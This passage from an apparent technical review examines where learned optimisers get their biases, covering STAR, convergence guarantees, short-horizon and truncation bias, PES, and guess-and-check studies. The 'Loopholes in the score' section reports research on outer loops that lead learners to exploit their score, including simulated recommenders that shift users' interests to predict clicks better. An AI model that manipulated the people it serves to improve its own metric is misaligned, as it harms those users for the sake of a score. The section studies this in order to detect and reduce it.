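- **Weight decay during meta-training** shrinks the black-box weights. This discourages the large learned steps that would break the upper limit in Theorem 1.
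- **The memory** consists of running averages, which cannot blow up on their own as a learned recurrent state can. The older rule already had this feature.

The formula still allows the black-box part to cancel g. But the controller gives meta-training an easier way to reduce the descent term, and weight decay discourages the large weights that cancellation might require.

### What the STAR experiments found

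Harrison and colleagues meta-trained separate versions on two small image-classification tasks. One used a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the other used a convolutional network on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The meta-objective was the average training loss over 2,000 inner steps. They compared STAR with the unmodified black-box rule and with a hyperparameter controller made by removing STAR's black-box part.

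STAR took less meta-training than the black-box rule and reached a better meta-loss. The black-box rule diverged when runs went past 2,000 steps, while STAR stayed stable for almost 100 times as many steps as in meta-training. Results varied between random seeds, and runs from bad seeds often diverged or oscillated, but the overall comparison held without these outliers.

They then applied the version trained only on Fashion-MNIST to 16 other tasks. One was training a small transformer language model with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The black-box rule diverged on this task, whereas STAR kept reducing the loss. On the four tasks the paper highlights, STAR performed about as well as Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, and occasionally much better. However, these results depended on choosing the right weight decay for STAR, so they do not show that one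 fixed setting works everywhere.

Neither STAR nor the hyperparameter controller was consistently better across the full set of tasks. The controller has STAR's descent term but no free direction, so much of STAR's stability on new tasks may come from the part people designed. If so, the design still succeeded, but meta-training contributed less.

In the ablations, where the researchers removed or varied one part at a time, each part had a different effect:

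- Without the descent term, meta-training was generally slower and ended with worse optimisers. The finished optimisers performed about equally well on Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.
- Dividing by v generally improved the meta-loss, but its effect on generalisation was mixed.
- Weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5 times the meta-learning rate kept long runs stable. At 1.0, it damped the updates too much. Low values usually did little harm to meta-training itself, so the meta-loss alone would not reveal the problem.

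Later designers have dropped some parts of STAR. In Celo2, which normalises the size of each update, Moudgil and colleagues got the best results by dropping the magnitude output for the learned direction. Validation loss on a language model with 30 million parameters was 3.812 without this output and 3.900 with it. Averaging the magnitude over each tensor, which they attribute to Harrison and colleagues, raised the loss to 4.075.

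STAR's designed biases concern training dynamics. Harrison and colleagues measured only training loss, and they say it is unclear whether these biases are the best ones for neural networks. For future work, they suggest a bias towards flat minima, which would favour some solutions over others.

### Guarantees that training cannot remove

Another line of work makes cancellation impossible. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) starts from a hand-written algorithm that shrinks the distance to the set of solutions by at least a constant factor γ at every step. Training may add any correction to this algorithm's updates that shrinks at least as fast as γᵗ, up to a polynomial factor. The combined algorithm still converges at the original rate, again up to a polynomial factor.

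The restriction excludes almost no useful algorithms. Martin and colleagues prove that, if the starting algorithm's update is suitably smooth, this form can express every algorithm that converges at the same rate, except unusual ones that keep moving between solutions. In *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, Martin and Furieri (2024) had already described all convergent algorithms for smooth non-convex problems in a trainable form.

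These guarantees don't determine which solution the algorithm reaches. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 halves its error at every step and ends at (1, 2). A learned update could add a correction of (1, −½) × 0.5ᵗ at each step, starting from t = 0. This correction shrinks fast enough to satisfy the condition, and it doesn't slow convergence because it points along the line of exact fits. The corrections add up to (2, −1), so the algorithm ends at (3, 1) instead. Designers have built in the convergence, but training can still determine which solution the algorithm reaches. The guarantee of linear convergence also applies only to problems where the starting algorithm is itself guaranteed to converge linearly, which excludes much of deep learning.

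### Practice tasks and imitation

Designers also shape a learned rule less directly, through their choice of practice tasks. STAR used one task at a time and relied on its structure to generalise. When Moudgil and colleagues removed the random rescaling of weights from Celo2's practice tasks, the validation loss of the 30-million-parameter language model rose from 3.812 to 4.417, a much larger change than from dropping the magnitude output. The rule had the same structure with and without the rescaling, so the difference in loss came from the practice tasks.

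Designers also choose the horizon, and a short one favours quick early progress. The meta-objective can aim for a bias more directly. Huang and colleagues use the meta-loss

(1 − s) × imitation loss + s × task loss

and raise s from 0 to 1 during meta-training. The imitation loss compares the rule's update with that of an expert, such as Adam or Muon, and scores direction and size separately. A weight of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on size worked best. At the start, the rule learns only to copy the expert, and by the end only the task loss counts, so that the rule can improve on the expert.

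In this design, meta-training is meant to undo part of the initial bias. Some of it seems to remain, because the choice of expert still affected how well the finished rule trained a language model. Huang and colleagues combined imitation with a method for meta-training on later parts of long runs. Together, these raised the accuracy of an image transformer trained with the parameter-by-parameter rule from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Imitation alone also helped considerably on a language task, and it kept meta-training stable when the long-run method would have disrupted it.

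### Designing robustness through the score

In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to design a preference among solutions. They wanted a rule that would produce image classifiers that still work on noisy images. They trained each classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, but calculated the meta-objective on separate validation images with added noise. The rule never received gradients from noisy images during meta-training, so it could only learn which ways of fitting clean images led to a good score on noisy ones.

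The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 shows how this can work. If each of the two inputs has independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss for any exact fit is ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²). This is 2.5σ² at (1, 2), about 2.8σ² at (5/3, 5/3) and 12.5σ² at (5, 0). A meta-objective with this noise would therefore favour a rule that ends at (1, 2), even though all three solutions fit the clean data perfectly and nobody wrote a penalty on large weights.

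The main experiment used Gaussian noise at a level of 0.05, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a four-layer convolutional network as the classifier. When the learned rule trained on clean images, it gave a lower loss at this noise level than Adam did, even when Adam trained on noisy images. Above a noise level of about 0.08, Adam with noisy training images did better. When the learned rule also trained on noisy images, which it had never done in meta-training, it beat every version of Adam at all the noise levels tested.

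The comparison with Adam does not isolate the effect of the noisy score. The rule received weight values and the step number as inputs, so it could learn to apply weight decay or lower its learning rate over time. The Adam baseline had only a tuned learning rate and could do neither, so the rule's advantage may partly reflect its greater flexibility. The designers chose robustness as the goal but left the method to meta-training.

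In a further experiment, Metz and colleagues used a better control, a learned rule meta-trained on clean validation images. They meta-trained the robust rule for seven kinds of image corruption, held out two others, and tracked results on four of the nine. With clean training images, the robust rule beat both Adam and the control on shot noise, which was included in its meta-training, and on the held-out frosted-glass blur. The control did better on brightness changes and, according to the appendix, on fog, although the main text gives brightness as the only exception. The noisy score therefore helped on one of the two held-out corruptions. Training directly on corrupted images greatly improved the results of Adam and both learned rules. On shot noise and frosted-glass blur, it also gave better results than the robust rule achieved with clean images.

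## Which biases does meta-training add on its own?

It is easier to see what meta-training contributes when designers build less into a learned rule. The recurrent rules of Maheswaranathan and colleagues are a good test case because they received only the current gradient. Each rule was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, with a linear readout that turned the network's memory into a step.

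### Useful habits

Meta-training used four tasks. The first two were random linear regression problems and the Rosenbrock function, a two-variable test problem with a curved valley. The third was a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two interlocking crescents of points, and the fourth was a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. Each rule's score was its average loss over 200 steps.

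The learned rule had a lower average loss on all four tasks than three hand-written optimisers, each tuned on each task by trying 2,500 settings. The three were momentum, Adam and RMSProp, which divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size.

The researchers held a rule's memory fixed, varied the incoming gradient and plotted the resulting step, a curve they call the update function. For gradient descent it is a straight line, and its slope is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which caps the effect of large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum moves the whole line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. The slope at a gradient of zero gives an effective learning rate, even for a rule with no explicit learning rate.

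An update function describes a rule in a single state. To study how the state changes, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in for as long as the gradient stays the same. Near a fixed point h*, the next state h′ depends almost linearly on the current state h and the gradient g:

h′ ≈ h* + J(h − h*) + bg

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the sensitivity of each part of the new state to each part of the old one, and b gives the sensitivity to the gradient. Along each eigenvector of J, the equation reduces to

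v′ = λv + ag + constant

This is the momentum formula, with the eigenvalue λ as the decay rate. After ten steps, about 35% of a gradient's effect remains if λ is 0.9, and about 90% remains if λ is 0.99.

One learned rule for linear regression had a single dominant eigenvalue, whose decay rate and learning rate matched the best settings for hand-written momentum. The researchers could calculate those settings exactly for this task. When they ran only the corresponding direction of the rule's memory, it behaved almost exactly like the full rule. With more meta-training, the rule beat momentum.

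The schedules are more surprising, because the rules did not take the step number as an input. A rule's memory can start away from the fixed point and drift towards it even if every gradient is zero. The effective learning rate changes as the memory drifts, so it depends on how many steps have passed.

Learning-rate adaptation also depends on the memory. When the researchers repeatedly fed a rule the same non-zero gradient, its state settled at a fixed point that depended on that gradient. On three tasks, these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large gradients pull the state towards one end of the curve, where the update function is shallower, so the effective learning rate falls. RMSProp instead achieves a similar effect by averaging squared gradients.

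Most of these mechanisms appeared across tasks, but their details varied:

| Mechanism | How it varied with the task |
|---|---|
| Momentum | One or two dominant eigenvalues on three tasks, several on MNIST |
| Gradient clipping | Almost unused on linear regression, much stronger on Rosenbrock |
| Learning-rate schedule | A clear warm-up and decay on linear regression and MNIST only |
| Learning-rate adaptation | An S-shaped curve of fixed points on three tasks, a line of fixed points at zero gradient on MNIST |
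| Different rates for different layers, and for weights and offsets | MNIST only |

On MNIST, the update function also took smaller steps as large gradients grew larger. This happened with several random seeds, and the researchers could not say whether it helped. They also warn that the link between layer and rate is only a correlation, since the rule may be responding to something else that varies with depth.

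The clipping probably comes partly from the architecture. The values in a GRU's hidden state are bounded, so a linear readout of them can only produce steps of limited size. Some flattening was therefore unavoidable, and meta-training determined how much the rule showed on each task.

These are all features of the training dynamics, and the study measured loss without checking which solutions the rules tended to reach. But clipping can change the solution. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2). If we cap each entry of the gradient at 1 and take very small steps, both weights grow at the same rate for most of the run and end at about (1.57, 1.72). A rule that learned to clip because it speeds up training could therefore become biased towards certain solutions, even if the score didn't reward that bias.

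### Why short runs favour small steps

Meta-training repeats the inner run thousands of times, so researchers usually make each inner run much shorter than a real training run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short inner runs favour learning rates that are too small for long runs.

They analysed a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, a simple model of training on small batches. Take one direction with curvature h and its minimum at zero. The noisy gradient is h(θ − c), where θ is the parameter and c is a random shift with mean zero and variance s². A step with learning rate α moves the parameter to (1 − αh)θ + αhc. If A is the expected squared distance from the minimum before the step, the value afterwards is

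A′ = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²s²

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is noise that the step adds. Each direction contributes ½hA′ to the expected loss, apart from a constant. If we add up the directions, differentiate with respect to α and set the result to zero, we get the learning rate that is best for the next step:

α = Σh²A / Σh³(A + s²)

Steep directions dominate both sums because h appears squared in one and cubed in the other. Suppose there are two directions:

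| | Curvature h | Squared distance A | Noise variance s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep direction | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flat direction | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

Training could remove a loss of 0.55 here, and 0.5 of that comes from the flat direction. Even so, the formula gives α = 0.11/1.1002, or about 0.1. A rate of 1 would make faster progress in the flat direction, but it would add so much noise in the steep one that the removable loss would rise to 0.99 after one step. A rate of 0.1 lowers it slightly, to 0.54.

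Over a longer run, the small learning rate does badly. After 250 steps at a rate of 0.1, the expected distance from the minimum along the flat direction is still 78% of its starting value, compared with 8% at a rate of 1. The larger rate adds noise, but this is easy to remove later by lowering the rate. A run with a rate of 1 for 230 steps and 0.1 for the last 20 ends with a removable loss of about 0.04, while a run at 0.1 throughout ends at about 0.33.

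Recalculating the best next step each time makes the problem worse. As the steep direction improves, the formula gives smaller and smaller rates, falling to about 0.02 by step 250. About 94% of the distance in the flat direction then remains.

Choosing each step greedily, meaning only for its effect on the next loss, is sometimes optimal. Wu and colleagues prove that with one direction and no momentum, the greedy rate A/(h(A + s²)) is best for every horizon. The same holds with many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise. Martens and Grosse showed earlier that, without noise, choosing both the learning rate and the momentum greedily gives the lowest loss that any gradient-based method can reach at each step. A greedy learning rate alone isn't enough, because in the example without noise, rates of 1 and then 100 reach the minimum in exactly two steps and the greedy rates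 don't. On these quadratic problems, the bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature, and most neural network training has both.

To measure how much a greedy schedule raises the final loss, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250. This last schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it, and during those steps the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

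They found the same pattern when they trained a small network on MNIST. The learning rate followed the schedule

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

and they tuned the starting rate α₀ and the decay exponent β for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best β for 100 steps was more than two orders of magnitude larger than the best β for 20,000, so the short horizon favoured a much faster decay. When they trained for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the 100-step schedule ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher than the 20,000-step one. The gap in classification error was less drastic, although the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still clearly undertrained.

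In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training by looking ahead five steps. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learning rate quickly dropped to a very small value from every starting point they tried, and progress slowed. When they removed the noise from the lookahead by using a single batch for all five steps, the learning rates became so large that training was unstable.

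Better meta-training would not fix this. Wu and colleagues used exact meta-gradients and far more computation than is practical, so that any failure would come from the score itself. They warn that poor meta-training can hide the problem by getting stuck at settings that happen to work well. A fixed descent term like STAR's does not prevent the problem either, since a step can go downhill and still be far too small.

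The experiments tuned only a learning rate and momentum, but Wu and colleagues argue that a more flexible learned rule could have the same bias. Such a rule can contain a schedule without an explicit learning rate. AdaGrad, a hand-written optimiser, for example, slows down over time because it divides by a growing sum of squared gradients. The decaying schedules that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found may partly reflect their 200-step runs, though nobody has tested this by repeating the study with longer runs.

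### Splitting a long run into windows

Scoring longer runs, the obvious response, makes the meta-gradient hard to use. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has one minimum at zero and a deeper one near 3.5. Starting from −1.2, an optimiser with low momentum stops at the first minimum, while one with more momentum continues to the second. With still more momentum, it swings between the two before settling in one of them. As the run gets longer, the final loss begins to change abruptly at certain momentum values, and the meta-gradient there becomes enormous.

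Researchers have therefore often used truncation, which splits a run of T steps into windows of K steps and updates the rule after each window. The windows cover the whole run, but each window's meta-gradient ignores how the rule's steps in earlier windows affected that window's losses.

Suppose a run has two windows with losses L₁ and L₂, and the rule has one parameter, θ. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be its values in the two windows. They are equal, but separate names let us track their effects. Suppose that

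- raising θ₁ by a small amount raises L₁ by the same amount,
- raising θ₂ raises L₂ by the same amount, and
- raising θ₁ lowers L₂ by three times the amount.

The true meta-gradient is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so meta-training should raise θ. Truncation drops the −3, which makes the gradient 2, so meta-training lowers θ instead.

With T = 1,000 and K = 4, the full meta-gradient contains 500,500 pairs of a step and a loss at that step or later. The windows keep 2,500 of these, or about 0.5%. The missing pairs may matter little if a step's effects fade quickly, but along the flat direction in the earlier example, benefits can build up over hundreds of steps.

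In a test by Metz and colleagues, the missing pairs changed the sign of the meta-gradient. They tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network on MNIST over runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. With short windows, meta-training lowered the rate and worsened the score. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients tended to point away from the true one. Windows early in a run pushed the rate up strongly, and the many later windows each pushed it down weakly. Windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate and improved the score.

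To make long windows usable, Metz and colleagues averaged the score over small random changes to θ, which smooths out the jumps. They estimated the gradient of this smoothed score both by backpropagation and by comparing the losses at randomly changed values of θ, and gave more weight to the less noisy estimate. They also lengthened the windows from 50 to 10,000 steps during meta-training. Rules trained with fixed windows of 10 or 100 steps did poorly, and windows of 1,000 gave very uneven results.

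In the same experiments, this rule's performance depended on which inputs its designers supplied. The rule had no memory of its own and failed to converge when the researchers removed its momentum inputs, but it did almost as well without the step number.

### Persistent Evolution Strategies

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces PES, a method that keeps short windows and recovers the missing pairs. PES builds on evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by adding random changes to θ and multiplying each change by the loss that follows. If changes in one direction tend to come with higher losses, the estimated gradient points that way.

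With ordinary truncation, a change of ε₁ in the first window gets credit only for L₁, and a new change of ε₂ gets credit only for L₂. PES differs in two ways:

1. Each randomly changed copy of the rule keeps training its own inner model from one window to the next, so the effects of ε₁ carry over into the second window.
2. PES multiplies the loss in each window by the sum of all changes so far. In the second window, this is (ε₁ + ε₂)L₂.

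The ε₁L₂ part supplies the −3 that truncation left out of the example. Later changes need no term, because they cannot affect a loss that has already occurred. In general, if ξₜ is the sum of the changes up to step t and σ² is their variance, the estimate is the average of

(1/σ²) Σ ξₜLₜ

over many copies. Vicol and colleagues prove that this is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed score. On a quadratic loss, it is also unbiased for the original score.

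In practice, the method updates θ in the middle of a run, so an inner model carries the effects of older versions of the rule. Small meta-training steps reduce this error. The estimate can also get noisier with more windows. In one test with a small language model, splitting a fixed text into more windows first reduced the variance, then increased it in proportion to the number of windows.

Vicol and colleagues meta-trained a learned rule to train a small network on CIFAR-10, using 1,000-step runs split into windows of only four steps. PES reached a lower average training loss than truncated evolution strategies, and its results varied less between starting points. They also tuned the kind of MNIST schedule that Wu and colleagues had used, over 5,000 steps in windows of 10 or 100. The truncated method settled on poor schedules, while PES found the region of good ones.

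PES removes truncation bias without changing the score, which is still the sum of losses over T steps. If T is 1,000, meta-training gets an unbiased gradient for a smoothed version of the 1,000-step score. The resulting rule may still take steps that are too small for a 100,000-step run. Wu and colleagues found this short-horizon bias even with exact meta-gradients, so removing truncation bias does not fix it. Later methods therefore also bring longer runs into meta-training.

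Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, adds another source of error. Changing the rule changes how the agent behaves, which changes the data it later learns from. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simple problem in which an agent chooses between options with unknown rewards. Meta-training set one learning rate for early learning and another for late learning. When the meta-gradient ignored the rule's effect on the data, meta-training moved away from the best nearby rates, even with no truncation.

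A correction for the effect on the data solved the problem but made the meta-gradient much noisier. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though perhaps not at every increase in length. In a second task, where the agent searched a grid for rewards, the window length largely determined which kind of solution meta-training reached. Evolution strategies learned quickly there but then became unstable. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every method they tried had severe drawbacks. The way researchers estimate the meta-gradient can therefore give a learned rule a tendency that does not improve the score.

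### Loopholes in the score

Meta-training can also improve a score in ways that designers did not want. Metz and colleagues meta-trained one version of their rule on training loss and another on validation loss. The first, whose score did not penalise overfitting, lowered training loss faster than tuned hand-written optimisers but did poorly on test data. The second reached a lower test loss than the hand-written optimisers.

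Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a less obvious loophole. A system that recommends news can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, but also by changing their interests or driving away users who are hard to predict. They call changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause such changes is hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

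They tested whether adding an outer loop could reveal a hidden incentive. Their main outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, PBT replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no noise at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number now, but reduces the error on the first number later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not do this, while those trained with PBT and a large population often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number.

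The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers set the inner learner to count only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it shows that the agent is giving up current reward to improve its later situation. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. With PBT, many learned to cooperate, and larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

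PBT scored each agent on its reward at the last step of an interval, so an agent could benefit from having cooperated earlier in that interval. This cannot explain why cooperation also appeared when intervals lasted a single step. For that case, Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward when PBT compares the agents.

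They separated the two explanations with control experiments. When they replaced PBT with an outer loop that followed the gradient of the total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tested the correlation without any outer loop, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Q-learning still led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs when it was set to count only the current reward. This required a specially chosen starting point, without which the agents always defected.

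The first of these controls suggests that fixing short-horizon bias could reveal an incentive to change the data, which truncation had hidden. PES gives a rule credit for its effects on later losses, including any that come from changing the data. This cannot happen on a fixed dataset such as CIFAR-10, where predictions do not affect later batches. Krueger and colleagues also did not test a learned update rule. Their outer loop, PBT, selects the learners' weights directly, which gives it more control than one that can only change how they learn.

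The researchers tested population-based training (PBT) on a simulated news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing someone an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. PBT selected recommenders only for accuracy. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT caused larger shifts than those trained without it when accuracy was above about 60%, and smaller shifts when it was below that. The researchers built both kinds of shift into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify them but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

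As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive got the benefit of changes to a copy. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not noticeably reduce the shifts in the recommender simulation. The copies there became less alike as their users changed, and Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable when the best behaviour differs between copies.

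## How can a designed bias be told from an emergent one?

Inspecting a finished learned rule is not enough to tell which of its biases people designed. For example, the gradient clipping in the recurrent rules of Maheswaranathan and colleagues probably came partly from the architecture and partly from meta-training. Separating the two takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Five tests and their limits

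| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the bias before meta-training | Whether the structure alone produces it | Whether meta-training will keep it, cancel it or add to it |
| Remove one design element | Whether the bias depends on that element | Why the designers included the element |
| Keep the structure and change the tasks or the horizon | Whether the bias depends on what meta-training rewarded | Whether the designers chose the tasks to get it |
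| Repeat with new random seeds | Whether chance affects the bias | Which of the things that all runs share causes a stable bias |
| Inspect the mechanism | How the rule produces the bias | Where the mechanism came from |

Measuring a bias before meta-training can show whether it comes from the optimiser's structure or from training, but not always whether it was designed. STAR has a downhill component from the start, so this test would detect it. The noise-robust rule of Metz and colleagues got its robustness from the meta-objective, so the test would presumably miss that robustness. It was still designed, because the researchers chose the meta-objective to produce it.

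Researchers can remove a design element from a finished rule, or remove it and repeat meta-training, as in the STAR ablations. The first experiment shows whether the finished rule relies on the element, though the rule may fail only because its other parts had adapted to it. In the second, meta-training may produce a substitute, as when a recurrent rule with no momentum inputs learns momentum by itself. If a bias survives the second experiment, the removed element may therefore still have been its source in the original rule.

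Changing the horizon or the tasks also changes how quickly a rule trains a model, so two rules compared after the same number of steps may differ only because one has reduced the training loss further. Comparing runs at the same training loss controls for this, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the control is incomplete, because two models can have the same total error but make errors on different examples.

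Comparing random seeds and analysing mechanisms give more limited evidence about a bias's origin. If a bias appears with several seeds, it isn't the result of a single lucky run, but its cause may still be unknown. Fixed-point analysis can show how a recurrent rule implements momentum, but not whether the momentum was designed or emerged from meta-training.

### A crossed comparison

Researchers can learn more by changing two factors in every combination. Suppose they meta-train rules with two architectures, A and B, on two task sets, and score each rule's bias from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented:

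| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Architecture B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Changing from task set 2 to task set 1 raises the score by 0.5 with either architecture. Changing the architecture from B to A raises it by 0.1 on either task set. The tasks therefore account for 0.5 of the 0.6 difference between the highest and lowest scores.

Now suppose that architecture B scores 0.2 on task set 1 instead of 0.7:

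| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Architecture B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Task set 1 still adds 0.5 with architecture A but adds nothing with B, so the strong bias needs both architecture A and task set 1. Statisticians call this an interaction. To get from B on task set 2 to A on task set 1, we have to change both factors, and the order affects how much of the increase we attribute to each. If we change the tasks first, the score stays at 0.2, so we attribute the whole 0.6 increase to the architecture. If we change the architecture first, we attribute 0.1 to it and 0.5 to the tasks. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the bias comes from the tasks.

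A comparison can mislead even when it shows no interaction. If scores vary by 0.1 between seeds, one run per combination cannot separate an architecture effect of 0.1 from chance. The result also depends on which options the researchers compare, since two nearly identical task sets would make tasks look unimportant. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. In the first table, task set 1 adds the same amount to the score for both architectures but multiplies it by 2.7 for A and by 3.5 for B, so someone who measured ratios would find a mild interaction.

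### What remains without gradient descent

Researchers have tried to isolate the optimiser's contribution in ordinary networks by removing the optimiser. A method called guess and check draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one fits. If the resulting networks also do well on new data, gradient descent cannot be the reason.

Guess and check still has a bias of its own, which depends on how we draw the weights. For the earlier equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, we could draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep the pairs that very nearly fit. These pairs scatter along the line of exact fits around (1, 2), which is also where gradient descent ends if it starts from zero. If we instead draw both weights uniformly between −5 and 5, the centre moves to (0, 2.5).

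Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that the two approaches find. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated this a million times. They stopped each run once the network fitted every training image, then recorded how it labelled 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images.

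Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each labelling. Guessing weights until they fit 10,000 images is not feasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only in the limit of infinite width. Labellings that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the random samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. They concluded that the architecture supplies most of the bias and that the choice of optimiser has a second-order effect. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported a similar match for two variants of SGD.

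In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues guessed weights at random until some fit a small training set, and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Their explanation, now known as the volume hypothesis, is that among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't, so even a random search will probably find them.

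*Neural Redshift* (2024) tested which design element this result depends on. The result held with a different loss function, but not when an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions replaced the usual network. Standard networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and on this account that is why the random solutions generalise.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used for SGD, which were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

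The large starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD almost stops before it can move the decision boundary away from the examples. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change which class they choose. When Peleg and Hein used SGD to further train networks that guess and check had found, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

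Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better with SGD but about the same with guess and check, so they attribute the gain from width to SGD. But because width helped only with SGD, the gain looks like an interaction between the architecture and the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and either worse or no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. These experiments used at most 32 training images and two classes, because the compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of images.

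*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which a network has to reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements. For a class of activation functions that includes the linear case, the paper proves that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. For linear networks with normalised random weights, it proves that guess and check gets better as the network gets deeper, until it generalises perfectly. Gradient descent generalised well throughout the experiments. Whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise can therefore depend on its width and depth, even in this simple setting.

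The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Instead of guessing, they used an algorithm that flips a few weights at a time and makes it less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. The strength of this correction gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They could then find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data, and compare it with the result of gradient-based training. For their basic network on MNIST, with ten classes, the results were:

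| Training images | Random weights | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank in most of the study's comparisons across three architectures and two datasets. One exception was a deeper network on MNIST, where it rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Full-batch gradient descent was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points in every comparison with 600 images, so the study suggests that the optimiser's role shrinks with more data but does not become negligible. It is unclear whether the trend continues with far more data or with ordinary weights.

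None of these studies tested a learned optimiser, but researchers could adapt the method by drawing an update rule's parameters θ at random, keeping the rules with a low enough meta-loss, and checking whether these share a bias with meta-trained rules. If they do, the bias probably comes from the rule's structure and the meta-loss rather than the meta-training method. A rule with 197 parameters is much smaller than the networks above, although scoring each random draw would take at least one full training run.

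### Searching for functions that are easy to learn

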